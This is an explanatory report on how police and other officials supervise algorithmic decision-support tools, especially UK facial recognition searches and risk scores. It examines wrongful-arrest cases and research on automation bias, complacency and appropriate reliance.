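# Training police and other public officials to supervise algorithmic decision-support tools

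## Police recommendation tools and the people who act on them

Police forces use a growing range of decision-support tools, which are software that gives a score, ranking, alert or suggestion to a person who then makes the decision. One program proposes names for an unknown face on CCTV footage, and another grades suspects by how likely they are to reoffend. In England and Wales, the government relies heavily on the human decision-maker. The Home Office states in its factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) that facial recognition is "not automated decision making" because police officers and trained operators always decide whether and how to use a suggested match.

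How much protection this gives depends on what the person can see, what they know and how much time they have. The face search is a useful example because two forces have published their procedure and some searches that went wrong have become public.

### One face search, from still to arrest

Retrospective facial recognition compares a stored image of an unknown person with a database of known faces after an event. South Wales Police has used it since 2017 and neighbouring Gwent Police since 2021. The steps below come from the April 2025 version of the two forces' *Policy Document for the use of Retrospective Facial Recognition Technology (RFR)*.

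Suppose someone steals from a shop and the shop's camera records his face. The investigator is the officer in charge of the case, who will decide what to do about any result. She has a still from the footage and any other evidence from the case, such as a witness's description, the time, and perhaps a car. She sends the still to the force's identification unit and explains why she needs a name.

An operator, who is an officer or staff member trained to run the search, then takes over. The operator must first be satisfied that the search has a lawful purpose and that the picture is fit to use. He picks the best frame, crops it to the face and may adjust the lighting, orientation or scale. This is the best time to reject a bad picture. If the operator rejects a blurred or steeply angled still at this stage, it cannot put anyone's name into the case. Otherwise, the software will compare it as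 long as it can find a face.

The software then turns the face into a template, a set of numbers describing its features, and compares it with the templates of custody images, the photographs that police take of people they detain. It returns a candidate list of the 50 most similar faces. The list contains 50 faces even if the police have never photographed the person they are looking for. At most one person on the list is the right one, and there may be none.

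The operator compares the faces on the list side by side or by overlaying them. They are supposed to allow for anything that could spoil the comparison, such as a head covering, glare or a known weakness of the software, and may also draw on local intelligence about the people on the list. They then decide whether there is a match, record the outcome and send it to the investigator. The operator is the only person in the chain whose job includes seeing the other 49 faces. Neither the policy nor its operating procedure requires the operator to send the rank or the score with the result.

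The policy's wording can also mislead, because "possible match" means both the faces the software returns and a face the operator has examined and thinks may be the right one. An investigator who receives a "possible match" needs to know which kind it is.

The investigator now has to compare the pictures herself, check the result against the descriptions in the case, and make further enquiries, including any that might lead away from the person named. She needs corroboration, meaning evidence for the conclusion that does not come from the tool's output. If the operator relied on local intelligence that the man is a known thief, and the investigator then counts his record as support for the match, she has counted the same fact twice. A Home Office *Summary* (2025) of tests on the national face-search software classes all such results as intelligence rather than evidence, meaning that police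 can use them to decide where to look but not as proof.

The last decision is whether to arrest. Errors before this point waste some work, but a mistaken arrest deprives someone of their liberty. Under South Wales Police and Gwent Police's *Standard Operating Procedure for the use of Retrospective Facial Recognition Technology (RFR)* (2025), an investigator who has a match must still form reasonable grounds to suspect the person and show that an arrest is necessary. The investigator must also consider gentler means, such as asking the person to attend voluntarily.

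A software search led police in South Wales to arrest the wrong man. The fullest account, *Mirren settles unlawful arrest claim against the Chief Constable*, comes from One Pump Court, the barristers' chambers that acted for him, so it gives his side. A member of the public had reported a stalker and supplied a picture. The software ranked the claimant, a Black man, 32nd in its list with a score of 37.3 per cent, well below the 70 per cent that the chambers considered reasonable. The operator still passed him on as a possible match. Officers arrested and handcuffed him, searched his home and car, and downloaded data from his devices. About 13 hours into his detention, his solicitor asked to see the picture and immediately saw that it showed someone else. The police agreed, and they settled the claim in late November 2025.

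Two months later Hampshire officers arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer in Southampton, for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a town he had never visited. *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) reports that his photograph was in the database because police had mistaken him for a suspect in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out, and then released him without charge. He waited 10 hours for Thames Valley Police officers to interview him. In Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, Choudhury says those officers told him they had known he was not the suspect once they had compared the footage with his picture.

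In both cases, comparing two pictures settled the matter. The operator and the investigator should each have made that comparison before the arrest. Thames Valley Police says its officers did, and it denied racial profiling on the ground that they had made their own assessment of the images. If so, a human review took place and missed the mistake. How often this happens is unknown. Both men found out how the police had come to suspect them, but others in their position may never do so.

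### Other tools, other reviewers

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist in real time and sends an alert showing the face from the camera beside the matching face from the list. An officer on the street compares the two and decides whether to approach, doing the work of both operator and investigator while the passer-by is walking away. The usual harm is a wrongful stop. Wilding reports that officers questioned Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, for more than 20 minutes and made him show identification. Thompson took the Metropolitan Police to the High Court in January 2026 over its use of the technology.

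A phone-based version lets an officer photograph someone who cannot or will not give a name. The Home Office's factsheet describes how officers used it to identify a barely conscious man who had jumped from a bridge, then passed his medication details to the ambulance crew. A wrong match would have given the crew another man's medical details.

A risk score is a number or a band, such as "high risk", attached to a suspect who may reoffend or to a victim who may be attacked again. A custody officer might use a suspect's score in deciding how to deal with him, and a safeguarding officer might use victims' scores in deciding whom to visit today. If a score is too high, a person may get police attention he would otherwise have avoided, or miss out on a lenient disposal he would otherwise have received. A score that is too low can leave a victim without protection. The reviewer has no pair of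 pictures to compare and cannot see the mistake by looking harder, because the predicted event has not happened yet.

Crime-location forecasts mark places and times on a map, and a supervisor sends patrols accordingly. If a street is wrongly marked, its residents meet more police than they should, and another street goes without a patrol. RUSI's *Data analytics and algorithmic bias in policing* (2019), which drew on interviews with British officers, raised concerns about this heavier policing of certain areas, possible discrimination claims from people with unfavourable scores, and officers coming to disregard whatever the tool left out.

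Number-plate readers raise an alert when a listed vehicle passes, and a patrol decides whether to pull it over. A misread digit or an out-of-date entry can lead the patrol to stop an innocent driver. Wilding has also revealed a police tool that searches plate-reader data for "suspicious" journeys, where the suspicion can be baseless even if the plate is correct.

Generative text assistants draft or summarise documents such as witness statements or long case files. The officer who adopts the text is its reviewer. If the officer misses an invented detail, it can reach a prosecutor who has no reason to doubt it. Omissions are even harder to notice, because the officer would have to read the original to find them.

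### Scores, thresholds and the two ways of being wrong

A score is a number that the tool attaches to a result. In a face search, it measures only how alike two templates are. The 37.3 per cent in the South Wales case was therefore a measure of similarity, not a 37 in 100 chance that he was the stalker. One Pump Court make an easy mistake in calling it a "probability score". Photographs of two brothers may well score higher than two photographs of one man taken ten years apart.

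The threshold is the score above which a tool reports a match or places a person in a risk group. Some live facial recognition systems used by police set it at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to a 2026 briefing by POST, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology. A passer-by who scores 0.61 sets off an alert and one who scores 0.59 does not, though the two faces resemble their watchlist pictures about equally well. The Home Office's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) explains that a lower threshold finds more wanted people but also wrongly flags more other people, and that it is up to the police to choose the balance. A candidate list can also have a threshold, or it can have a fixed length. If the list in the South Wales case had stopped at 70 per cent, the operator would not have seen the man in 32nd place.

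A false positive flags the wrong person or a risk that does not exist, as when a camera picks out a commuter who resembles a wanted man. A false negative misses a real match or risk, as when the wanted man walks past and the system does not flag him. Reviewers are well placed to catch false positives because these appear on their screens, but most false negatives are never shown to them. In a retrospective search, the operator can also cause a false negative by passing over the right face.

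How far a reviewer should trust an alert depends most on the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is among the cases put to the tool. The tool's accuracy figures do not include it. The Home Office guide gives a live system an 89 per cent chance of recognising someone on the watchlist and, at worst, a 1 in 6,000 chance of wrongly flagging someone who is not. If 60,000 people walk past and 10 of them are on the list, the officer can expect about 9 correct alerts and 10 false ones, so slightly more than half of all alerts are wrong. If 100 of them are on the list, the same system at the same setting would produce about 89 correct alerts and still only 10 false ones. Real deployments have done much better than this worst case. POST reports 10 false alerts out of 2,077 for the Metropolitan Police in 2024–25.

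Retrospective facial searches can have a very low yield. In 2023–24 Police Scotland ran 3,813 searches on the Police National Database, which all UK forces can search, and obtained 57 leads, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025). Presumably some of the other searches failed because the person was not in the database and others because the images were poor. Operators there have to be ready to reject all the suggested matches in nearly every search.

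### How much of this there is

The Home Office says the Police National Database holds about 19 million searchable custody images, while POST gives 16.5 million facial records. Forces made 3,360 face searches on it in 2014 and nearly 20,000 in 2021. Wilding found that the number reached 85,000 in 2022, after the Home Office upgraded the software. POST counts 252,798 retrospective searches in 2024. By November 2026, UK law enforcement was making more than 300,000 requests a year, according to *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, Biometric Update's account of a national inspection. Use varies widely between forces, and several made fewer than a thousand requests in the year to March 2026.

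Live facial recognition is growing faster. Cameras scanned 8.6 million faces in 2025, up from 4.7 million in 2024, according to Wilding. Thirteen of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using it in March 2026, and the Home Office plans to buy 40 more vans so that every force has access. The data protection regulator, the ICO, observes in *Facial recognition in policing* that many of the newer users had no experience of using the technology in public places.

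The government also wants the police to use more AI tools of other kinds. In January 2026 the Home Office said it would spend £115 million over three years on AI and automation for the police, part of it on a National Centre for AI in Policing, known as Police.AI. The centre is to oversee how forces develop and deploy these tools, which each force has so far largely decided for itself. In May the *New Statesman* (2026) found that the centre's structure and leadership were still unclear. Police chiefs expect AI to do six million hours of work a year, equivalent to freeing 3,000 officers. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the promise of human review, because the time officers spend checking results reduces the time the tools save.

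For now, facial recognition accounts for a minority of identifications, even in London. The Metropolitan Police identified 10,431 suspects from images in 2024–25, 2,126 of them through facial recognition, according to figures that a former detective obtained and the *New Statesman* published. A London investigator may therefore handle many cases between one face-search result and the next. The operators who run the searches do so regularly, but there are few of them. Biometric Update reports a survey of 779 users of the national database, 13 per cent of those eligible, which implies about 6,000 in all. Far more investigators may receive a result. *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, the announcement of the 2026 findings of HMICFRS, the policing inspectorate, reports that some of the less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate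 a match.

The government relies on operators, investigators and patrol officers as the safeguard. They see different information at different times, and some have far less time than others to review it. What must each of them know and be able to do to catch a tool's errors?

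## Automation bias and the errors it is confused with

A reviewer who knows how a tool goes wrong can still miss its mistakes by relying on it too heavily. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to give an automated suggestion more weight than it deserves and to neglect other information. It produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong suggestion. For example, an investigator might arrest a man identified through a face search even though the witness described someone a foot taller. In an omission error, a person misses something because the tool did not flag it. For example, a safeguarding officer might have a neighbour's report of screaming but not visit the victim because the risk score was low.

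In both examples the officer had contrary information and did not use it. Without the witness and the neighbour, the tool would have been just as wrong, but it would be harder to blame the officer's judgement. Automation bias, which is in the person reading the output, also differs from bias in the tool, where the software makes more mistakes with some groups of people than with others.

The idea comes from research on cockpits. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues traced the two errors to pilots' use of automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The pilot takes a mental shortcut, reading the computer's message instead of checking the instruments.

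### Experiments in simulated cockpits

Mosier and colleagues studied pilots of "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the dials. In simulated flights that gave them chances to make both errors, professional pilots made them. But people also overlook things when no computer is helping them, so these mistakes alone don't show that automation was the cause. To test that, researchers had to give the same task to people with and without an automated aid.

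Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, *Automation*, describes such an experiment with 80 students. Each student flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 of these events in all. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave the wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

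Of the six events that the aid failed to announce, students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44, or 41 per cent. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3 per cent. (Skitka gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65 per cent in her discussion, but her average of 2.44 misses works out to 59 per cent.) The aided students made commission errors even more often, following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, although the reading that contradicted each instruction was on the same screen.

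Even so, the aided students did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for the others. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about 6 fewer on the 12 it got wrong. Similarly, a police force's overall results might improve after it buys a tool, while its officers become much worse at the cases in which the tool fails.

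Skitka found that students working in pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as students working alone. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, with the second student told to help watch the instruments. A parallel NASA study found that two-person crews of pilots made these errors too. The comparison with a face search is loose, because the operator and the investigator work one after the other, but it gives a reason to doubt that adding a reviewer will catch more errors.

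The students who followed instructions that their own gauges contradicted might have failed to look at the gauges, or they might have looked and believed the computer anyway. To separate these explanations, Skitka gave 70 other students a written emergency in which the computer reports a fire in engine 1 while the gauges show that engine 2 is failing. The students had to choose which engine to shut down. Each answered 18 versions, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges and the distance to the nearest airport. With choices to follow the computer scored +1 and choices to follow the gauges scored −1, the average was 0.01, which is practically no preference. Students mostly followed whichever source was described as more reliable. They also showed no general preference for the computer in two further scenarios, about a car and a nuclear power station.

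Skitka concluded that the students in the flight task had mostly failed to look at the gauges. She found this encouraging, because getting people to look should be easier than changing a belief that computers know best. However, the written scenarios gave students both readings and told them how reliable each was, whereas an investigator gets a name and perhaps a photograph and has to find whatever might contradict them.

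### Why people stop looking

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, brought together research on automation bias and on complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system that usually works. Until then, researchers had mostly studied the two separately. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap, and that in both, a person gives too little attention to the information that would reveal the automation's mistake.

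In their model, how much attention people give a system depends on their own dispositions, the system's reliability and their other tasks. When the system is right, a person who did not check suffers no harm and learns that checking is a waste of time. He then checks less, and he has no reason to change as long as the system keeps working. A failure that he notices makes him more careful again. This suggests that a very reliable tool can be the hardest to supervise, because its reviewer so rarely sees it fail.

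In some of the experiments Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, people opened the information that contradicted the advice and still followed the advice. They suggested that a person can look at something without properly taking it in. This could explain Alvi Choudhury's arrest, if Thames Valley Police are right that their officers compared the images beforehand.

Researchers have proposed several causes for the loss of attention, including a preference for mental shortcuts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this preference a strong predictor of automation bias. It cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort. Police software could also discourage corrections if an officer can accept a result with one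 click but has to write a paragraph to reject it.

Another proposed cause is that people think the machine is better than they are. In the same experiment, people with a more favourable attitude to AI corrected fewer mistakes. But this belief cannot be the only cause, because Skitka's students followed their aid even though they underrated it and knew the gauges were perfect. They guessed that it announced about 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent.

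People may also feel that the machine shares the responsibility. Among 39 students, those who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility for watching the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, and some students may have given that explanation because they had done badly. In police work, people can also shift responsibility to each other, with the operator expecting the investigator to check and the investigator assuming that the operator already has.

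The evidence on workload is less clear. In theory, busy people have less attention to spare, so they rely on the tool more. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, notes that time pressure increased reliance on automation in some experiments and reduced it in others. An officer who has seconds to judge a live facial recognition alert might therefore accept it too readily or ignore it altogether. An aid also doesn't necessarily free up attention. Skitka's students who had the aid found the task just as difficult as those without it, and they did no better with the joystick.

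### Similar errors with different causes

Automation bias is easily confused with other errors people make when they use a computer to reach a decision. A police force that mistakes one error for another may try the wrong remedy.

Complacency can set in before the tool has given any wrong advice. Suppose an officer in a live facial recognition van stops watching the video because the system has worked all month. He is complacent at that point. If a camera then freezes and he misses a wanted man walking past in plain view because no alert sounded, he has also made an omission error.

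Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate close to the first figure one sees. Suppose a sergeant sees a risk score of 80 out of 100, reads the whole file and settles on 70. If the screen had shown 30, she would have settled on 45. She neither accepted the score nor neglected the file, and a colleague's guess would have influenced her in the same way. The score would have influenced her much less if she had written down her own estimate before seeing it.

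Confirmation bias can occur without a tool. An investigator who is sure that the ex-boyfriend is guilty looks for sightings that put him near the house and never asks who else was there. Confirmation bias can also follow automation bias. An officer who has accepted a face-search result may then take the suspect's vague account of his evening for a lie.

Selective adherence is following advice when it fits what one already believes and ignoring it when it does not. For example, a custody officer might accept every "high risk" score for suspects with a reputation but override the same score for suspects who seem respectable. An officer with automation bias would accept the score for both. Telling the first officer to be more sceptical of the software might make things worse, since he could apply that scepticism to the scores he already dislikes.

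Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which a person rejects algorithmic advice that would have improved the decision. For example, a safeguarding officer might see the tool rate an obviously dangerous man as low risk and ignore it from then on. When it later correctly flags a victim she had thought safe, she does not visit. A police force that guards only against automation bias could make this error more common.

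Skitka also noticed that a preference for action might explain some commission errors in the flight task, where the aid usually told students to do something while the gauges often implied that they should do nothing. The car and nuclear scenarios tested this by varying which source called for action. People leaned towards acting when acting carried little risk or when doing nothing could be disastrous, even if the source that called for action was the less reliable one. An officer who sends a patrol after a doubtful "high risk" score may be showing the same preference, and might have sent it just as quickly after a doubtful phone call.

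### A correct match that nobody checked

Suppose an investigator receives a face-search result and treats the man it identifies as a suspect without comparing the photographs. The match is correct. Did she show automation bias, or did she sensibly rely on a tool that matches faces better than she does?

She has made no commission error, because the suggestion was right. If automation bias means only the errors, as in the 1998 wording, she has not shown it. Other definitions are based on conduct rather than outcome. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), a paper about language models, counts relying on an AI system without adequate verification as over-reliance. By that standard she over-relied without making an error, if adequate verification included a comparison.

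There is a serious argument for her deference. Suppose the software and the operator together are right about 95 results in 100, while she would be right about 80 from the same photographs. If she overrules them whenever she disagrees, her decisions will be right only 80 times in 100, so she would do better not to judge the faces herself. People defer to better judges all the time, and nobody accuses a detective of bias for not repeating a laboratory's chemical analysis.

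Even if the software is better than the investigator at comparing faces, it may not be better at judging who committed the crime. She may know that the man it matched was in prison that day, or that the witness saw a tattoo he does not have. The software lacks this information, so her judgement can add something even if she is poor at comparing faces. But her evidence can also be wrong, because a witness can misremember a tattoo. This makes her task harder than that of Skitka's students, whose gauges were always right. Sometimes she will be right to believe the match and doubt the witness, and if she does so after weighing both, she is not showing automation bias.

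The time a check takes also matters. Suppose one in 200 results is wrong and a two-minute comparison would reveal the mistake. Officers would then spend just under seven hours checking for each mistake they found. The man in the South Wales case had been in custody for about 13 hours when his solicitor looked at the picture. With figures like these, skipping the comparison is hard to defend, even for an officer who trusts the operator and is usually right to.

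Whether the officer showed automation bias depends on what she would have done if the result had been wrong. If she would have noticed the tattoo or the prison record, she was relying on the tool while staying alert to errors. If she would have accepted any name, her acceptance is no evidence that this one is right, yet the custody sergeant and later the prosecutor may count it as a second opinion. A single correct case cannot show which is true, so someone has to see how she handles wrong results.

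### Why agreement rates mislead

A force cannot reliably detect automation bias by counting how often officers agree with the tool, as the worked example below shows. Very high agreement can look like rubber-stamping, and a healthy number of overrides (decisions to depart from the tool's suggestion) can look like independent thought.

Suppose a tool is right in 90 of 100 cases, and two officers review all 100.

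| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right results accepted | 90 of 90 | 82 of 90 |
| Wrong results accepted | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Agreement with the tool | 92 of 100 | 92 of 100 |
| Correct decisions | 98 of 100 | 82 of 100 |

Both officers agree with the tool 92 times and override it 8 times, so a manager who saw only the agreement rate could not tell them apart. Officer A correctly overrides eight of the tool's ten mistakes. Officer B overrides eight correct results and accepts all ten mistakes, so he does worse than the tool would have done without him.

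The reason is simple arithmetic. Let *a* be the share of right results that an officer accepts and *w* the share of wrong ones. With this tool,

agreement = 0.9 × *a* + 0.1 × *w*

For A this is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2, and for B it is 0.9 × 0.911 + 0.1 × 1, both of which come to 0.92. The two unknowns cannot be worked out from this total alone, and *w*, the one that bears on automation bias, has little effect on it. If the tool were right 99 times in 100, the totals for an officer who accepted every mistake and one who accepted none could differ by only one percentage point.

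The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Measuring it requires reporting *a* and *w* separately. Officer A accepts 20 per cent of the wrong advice and rejects none of the right advice. Officer B accepts all of the wrong advice and rejects about 9 per cent of the right advice, so he makes both kinds of error, which an average would not show separately.

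Even *w* needs careful interpretation, because B might have got those ten cases wrong without the tool if the photographs were very poor. In that case the tool did not mislead him, though he still failed as a safeguard. Researchers have addressed this problem in several ways. Skitka compared students who had the aid with students who did not. *Stuck on Suggestions* counts cases in which a person first judged correctly and then changed the answer after wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. It looks only at wrong advice on easy tasks, where people had a fair chance of spotting the mistake.

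A more basic difficulty is that a police force often does not know which results in live cases were wrong. It would need seeded tests, in which many cases with known answers are placed among real or realistic work. With only 10 wrong results, an officer who accepts 2 could plausibly have a true acceptance rate of anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent. To detect omission errors, the test should also include cases where the tool should have suggested something but didn't, because *a* and *w* describe only what happens when it makes a suggestion.

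### Automation bias with present AI systems

The early experiments used simple aids that announced events. Bengio and colleagues report evidence of automation bias with AI as well, including in medical diagnosis, and say that the evidence for tasks done with generative AI has grown since January 2025. The size and persistence of the bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. In one study they cite, people who wrote with a chatbot's help produced text that leaned towards the opinions the chatbot suggested, and their own opinions moved the same way. The study measured opinions rather than memories, but if drafts also alter memory, an officer who edits a machine-drafted witness statement may be checking it against a memory of the interview that the draft has already changed.

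*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* warns that fluent and persuasive language may make automation bias worse. Part of its evidence is a count of over-reliance cases, which three language models identified among 1,339 reports in a public database of AI incidents. Such a count can show that over-reliance occurs but not how often, because hardly anyone reports failing to check when nothing went wrong.

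A related danger is loss of skill. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had fallen by 6 per cent three months after they began working with it. This is not automation bias, since a clinician who has lost the skill may be paying full attention. But it would make automation bias harder to correct, because an operator who now rarely compares faces without a ranked list could try hard to catch the list's mistakes and still fail.

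How much these findings apply to police officers depends on whom the researchers tested. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks like their own work, and the evidence of bias was much weaker in the studies that did detect it in such experts. The survey suggests that much of the effect in earlier studies may come from participants who had no reason to check. Parasuraman and Manzey had concluded that experts are susceptible too, which is compatible with the survey if expertise reduces the bias without removing it.

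*What is Human in Judgment?* supports the same conclusion. The odds that a West Point participant followed wrong advice were about 60 per cent lower than for a comparable member of the public, after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, performance in practice rounds and attitudes to AI. The reason is unclear, since people who enter a military academy differ from the public in many ways besides their training. Participants' beliefs about AI and their experience of it made no detectable difference. In the experiment with 2,784 people, by contrast, participants with a favourable attitude to AI made fewer corrections.

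Police officers are doing their own job when they review a result, which should help them avoid automation bias, but the type of task also matters. Most of the studies in the survey that found automation bias asked people to predict something, such as whether an offender would commit another crime, and the survey suggests that the difficulty of such tasks increases the bias. A face-search operator compares two photographs, whereas a custody officer with a risk score has to make a prediction, much as the online workers did. Unlike them, the officer has the suspect in front of him and has probably already formed an opinion.

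## How police officers and officials respond to algorithmic advice

Police officers usually know more about the situation they are judging than the students in Skitka's flight task, who knew nothing about a gauge until they looked at it. Officers may have worked the same streets for ten years or arrested the suspect before, and when software contradicts them they may decide that it is wrong. The few studies of officials find that they rarely defer outright. They weigh the advice against their own view and trust it more when the two agree. People who compare fingerprints or strangers' faces have less knowledge to draw on, and a computer's output influences them more.

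### Dutch officers and a mock AI system

In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) asked 124 Dutch police officers to choose where to intercept fleeing offenders. In an online survey, each officer read up to three short scenarios: a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. The officer could go to either of two places to help seal off the area, and a mock AI system recommended one of them. The system was modelled on one the Dutch police were developing.

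The researchers knew from earlier interviews which place most officers would choose. Officers had said, for instance, that cash-machine robbers almost always escape by the motorway in fast cars, so only the place near the motorway fitted their professional judgement. The researchers randomised which place the system recommended and whether it gave a reason.

Officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7. Without an explanation, advice that fitted professional judgement scored 5.26 on average and advice that went against it scored 4.73. With an explanation, the averages were 5.25 and 4.98. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated the gap between the two kinds of advice at 0.38 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62). Explanations made no significant difference. They may have slightly raised trust in advice that went against professional judgement,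 but 294 answers were too few to tell. Retired officers in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) trusted a predictive policing tool more when it gave explanations in both text and pictures, but they made no better decisions.

Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias rather than automation bias, and that they trust and follow advice that confirms what they already thought. The finding about trust is fairly solid, but the difference was small. Officers trusted confirming advice 0.38 of a point more than contradictory advice, and even the contradictory advice scored above the middle of the scale. The evidence about following advice is weaker, because the researchers tested it only through trust. Each extra point of trust multiplied the odds that an officer followed the recommendation by about 1.28, and the confidence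 interval only just excludes no effect. At that rate, the 0.38-point difference would raise an officer's chance of following the advice from, for example, 50 to 52 per cent. Contradictory advice may also have made officers less likely to follow it for reasons other than trust, but the analysis does not measure that.

The officers' caution may have been reasonable. An officer who knows that robbers take the motorway has a good reason to doubt a system that sends her somewhere else. The scenarios had no right answer, so the experiment cannot show whether the officers' judgement was better or worse than the system's advice.

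The officers had also used the system three times at most. Selten and colleagues point out that automation bias mainly occurs in fields where people have long used highly reliable systems. After a year of good advice, the officers might well have deferred to the system more.

### When the advice fits a stereotype

An officer's existing opinion may also be a prejudice. Selten and colleagues discuss experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in which participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Participants who believed an algorithm had made the prediction were no more inclined to follow it than those who believed a human expert had made it.

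In a second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

A reviewer who behaves like this can make a fair tool's results unfair. Suppose a risk tool wrongly rates 100 white suspects and 100 Black suspects as high risk, and a custody officer corrects the ratings of 60 of the white suspects but only 30 of the Black suspects. After the review, 40 white suspects and 70 Black suspects are still wrongly rated as high risk.

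Not every official necessarily does this. Officials who know that colleagues or a court may examine their decisions for discrimination have a reason to guard against it that participants judging an imaginary teacher lacked. But the experiments cast doubt on the idea that human review will automatically remove a tool's bias. Selten and colleagues add that a fair tool may also fail to correct a biased officer, because he will distrust the recommendations that ought to change his mind.

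### Child protection staff and risk scores

Police safeguarding officers who use risk scores have much in common with the council and county staff who decide which children may need protection. Snow (2021), in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed 13 practitioners in children's services about three tools, two in the UK and one in the United States. The American tool gave a risk score to a team that decided which reports of abuse to investigate. One UK tool was a dashboard that flagged children who met set criteria, and the other produced a two-page brief summarising the risks. The five practitioners offered the brief were not yet using it, so they could only say what they expected to do.

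Nine of the 13 combined the tool's output with their own judgement and were willing to change a decision because of it. Five ignored the tool and one deferred to it. (The numbers add up to more than 13 because Snow put some people in more than one group.)

One member of the American team used the score to check decisions to take no action. A score of 20 was a reason to review the case again, though not always to change the decision. The team member also said the tool was a reminder to ask whether the team was dismissing a family only because it had seen them so often. This is close to how designers hope such tools will be used. But the same practitioner liked being able to guess the scores in advance, and users who trust a tool because it agrees with them will be less ready to accept a score that contradicts them.

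Snow found signs of bias in seven of the nine practitioners who combined the tool with their own judgement. In one of her imaginary cases, the tool rated a boy as low risk apart from some concern about his school attendance. Snow told the practitioners that a week earlier someone had closed an almost identical case and the child had turned out to be suffering abuse. Several said they would then treat the boy's case more cautiously. Snow calls this a bias towards whatever comes easily to mind, but concedes that it might be a reasonable response to new information. One recent mistake is some evidence, though weak, that cases like this are riskier than they look.

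The practitioners who ignored their tool tended to know little about it. Some thought it relied on old, fixed data or could not use case notes, although both AI tools used case notes and regularly updated their data. Others had been embarrassed by it, including one who visited a school to discuss a child the dashboard had flagged as high risk and learned that the child had died.

People who knew about such faults did not always reject the tool. Another practitioner knew that the same dashboard was out of date, so she used it to choose which children to discuss and asked partner organisations for current information two weeks before the meeting. Practitioners who had the same training on the same tool differed greatly in how well they understood it, so the training did not explain who used it well.

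The one practitioner who deferred to the tool had said earlier in the interview that the number of flags would not guide her decision. Snow then described a case in which the tool had given five flags to a child the practitioner had met and had no concerns about, and the practitioner said she would investigate at once. Her answer shows the limits of interviews, because people may sincerely believe they weigh a tool's advice and then do something else.

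Snow suspects that the practitioner was being cautious rather than deferential. Nobody in the study said they would let a low score override their own judgement and drop a case. Missing a case of abuse can lead to a child's death, which is far worse than wasting an afternoon on an unnecessary visit that may upset a family. Police officers who assess victims face a similar choice, so they may accept high scores and discount low ones for reasons that have little to do with trust in software.

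An organisation can also decide in advance how closely its staff should follow an algorithm's advice. Selten and colleagues cite Meijer and colleagues' comparison of similar predictive policing systems in the Netherlands and Germany. Dutch officers treated their system as a "helping hand", while German officers could not depart as easily from their system's recommendations. A German patrol that followed a recommendation may have been obeying the rules rather than showing automation bias.

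### The order of a fingerprint list

A fingerprint search works much like a retrospective face search, but it starts from a mark left at a crime scene, and a fingerprint examiner reviews the candidates.

Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, ran a large test of this work by slipping prepared lists into the routine casework of 23 qualified examiners, who did not know they were being studied. The lists covered 160 crime-scene marks of medium or low quality and had 10 or 20 candidates each. Each examiner made 2,400 comparisons in all. Most lists left out the right print, because examiners also find no match in most real searches. In the rest, the researchers put the right print at or near the top or bottom. They also altered the software's scores for the prints.

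The position of the right print in the list affected whether examiners missed it, especially when they spent little time on the comparison. When they identified a wrong print, it was more likely to come from the top of the list, even when the right print was further down. Altering the scores did not affect whether they recognised the right print.

The participants were experts who thought they were doing real casework, so the result deserves more weight than most laboratory findings. It does not prove that they trusted the software too much, because people tend to prefer the first item in a list even when the order is random, as Dror and Wertheim note. In an ordinary search, the right print is also more likely to be near the top, so it makes sense to look hardest there. This habit does harm when the software ranks the right print low or puts a very similar print from someone else first.

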